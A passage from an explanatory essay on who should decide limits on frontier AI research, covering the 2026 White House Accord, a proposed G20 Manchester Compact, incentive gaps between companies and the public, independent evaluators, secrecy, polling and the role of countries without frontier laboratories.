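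Zach Stein-Perlman raised a larger objection in a comment on the same post. If companies stop training but continue their research, they will accumulate better algorithms, and a rival who stole them could end the slowdown at once. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute or delay deployment. The proposal also has a simpler problem with enforcement, since there is no outside authority and the companies would be making rules that apply only to themselves.

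### The White House Accord and the Manchester Compact

Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and company board oversight as its main elements. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that the signatories called it "morally binding" and left room for later legislation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

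*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is harsh but largely fair, because each company's management and board would make the important decisions. In December the White House set deadlines for hiring outside auditors, which may make it easier to see whether a company keeps its promises. However, the Accord contains no limit on research for auditors to enforce.

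Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a Manchester Compact, in which governments would agree on principles. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

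Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The warning would support stricter measures than the four aims, none of which mentions limits on research. G20 governments decide by consensus and their declarations aren't legally binding, so a Compact would depend on each country passing its own laws.

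| Proposal | Who would decide | Research | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Congress and a regulator | Limits use of the newest model | No | No |
| Amodei's tests and thresholds | Government, perhaps through licensed testers | Only as part of a risk assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Pachocki's common limits | Developers jointly | No | Yes | Indirectly |
| White House Accord | Companies, their boards and auditors | No specific limit | Companies' own controls | Companies' own controls |
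| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | No specific limit | Depends on later standards | Depends on later standards |

None of these proposals would stop a researcher from publishing a remaining breakthrough. The NSA's plans for AI code-breaking come closer, but they cover only one field, where the harm is unusually clear. Miotti wants countries to prohibit superintelligence and to use sanctions, export controls or intelligence cooperation against anyone who tries to build it. Even that proposal relies mainly on the chip and data-centre industry, which is visible.

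### Expertise and conflict of interest

The best argument for letting the laboratories decide is that they know the most about the research. Officials who don't understand a method may forbid something harmless or approve something dangerous. Governments are also slow. Amodei notes that AI can change completely in the years Congress may take to pass a law.

But a company that judges the danger perfectly can still make the wrong choice for everyone else. Suppose a breakthrough would earn a company $200 billion if all goes well, and a disaster would wipe out the company's whole value of $1 trillion. Considering only its own finances, the company gains on average as long as the probability *p* of disaster satisfies

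(1 − *p*) × 0.2 > *p* × 1,

which means any risk below about 17%. Now suppose that the public would gain ten times as much as the company, $2 trillion, but that the disaster would cost the world $100 trillion, a little less than a year's global output. For the public the break-even risk is about 2%. Between 2% and 17%, the company and the public want opposite things even if they agree on every fact. The figures are invented, and many people at AI companies care about more than money, but limited liability makes the gap worse in practice because shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

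The decision could be divided between specialists and elected governments. Specialists can estimate how much a method would improve a model and whether existing safeguards would be adequate. How much risk to accept for faster cures or higher incomes is a political question, and an AI researcher's view on it deserves no more weight than a nurse's. Elected governments can set the limit on risk, while laboratories supply evidence and independent evaluators check it.

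Evaluators need to be independent of the companies they examine. If a laboratory can choose and pay its own tester, it may look for a lenient one, as issuers of mortgage securities did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could instead assign testers at random and pay them from a common levy. Inspectors could also work on site permanently, and Scher mentions that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors at an AI laboratory would need to know what research it is doing, not just test the finished model. When a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's full report, the company was free to refuse.

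### Security secrecy and public consent

Governments have interests of their own. An intelligence agency that reviews a dangerous method may want to use it, and a president who can block a model may be tempted to favour friendly companies. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios, compares the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warns that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Letting governments decide therefore removes the profit motive but can replace it with military rivalry.

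Secrecy makes this hard to correct. An official often can't explain in public why a result is dangerous without giving part of it away, so voters can't judge whether the decision was sensible. They can still consent to the procedure. Parliament or Congress could publicly define which kinds of result officials may restrict, for how long, and who hears appeals. An appeals panel could include outside scientists with security clearances. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, orders expire unless officials renew them, and inventors can seek compensation. Both features are worth copying, but the Act also has a flaw, which is that inventors under an order can't explain to the public what they have lost.

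Surveys suggest many people want government to be cautious. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. In a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. In a YouGov poll in Britain in January 2025, 60% favoured banning AI smarter than people.

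These polls give elected governments a reason to act on training and release, but they are weak evidence that the public consents to secret control over research. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, and ControlAI, Miotti's organisation, commissioned the British poll. All three surveys also predate the events of 2026. More importantly, their questions were about building dangerous AI or regulating it in general. Somebody who wants to delay superintelligence may still object to officials censoring a scientific paper, and good data on that question are lacking.

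### Countries without frontier laboratories

If a breakthrough led to a disaster, people in Nigeria and Brazil would suffer along with people in California, though the Nigerian and Brazilian governments would have had no part in the decision. A common democratic principle is that everyone seriously affected by a decision should have some say in it. Applied strictly, this would give the roughly four fifths of the world's population who live outside the United States and China a strong claim to be heard.

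Giving every country a vote might make agreement impossible, and some governments would use their seat to obtain the technology for themselves. But countries without frontier laboratories can still have influence. As Miotti points out, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines TSMC needs to produce them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore do more to limit large training runs than most of the G20, though they have no special influence over a method that needs few chips.

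Countries with no frontier AI company also have reasons to distrust a restriction that the leaders design. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, points out that Anthropic called for a possible pause days after reportedly filing to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. People in these countries could easily share the suspicion that the leaders want to stop others from catching up.

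The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial model for restricting AI research. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. A similar bargain for AI might give countries that accept limits on research cheap access to existing models, a share of the medical benefits and a vote on when to lift the limits. Some governments would be wary of another such promise because the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

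More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits on superintelligence, according to Miotti, so some politicians outside the two leading countries already want a say in the decision. Burnham says elected governments should shape AI's future, but some G20 governments, including China's, were not freely elected, and an agreement without China would exclude one of the two countries that matter most. He has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which would help them judge the risks themselves, although the institute depends largely on what the laboratories choose to show it.
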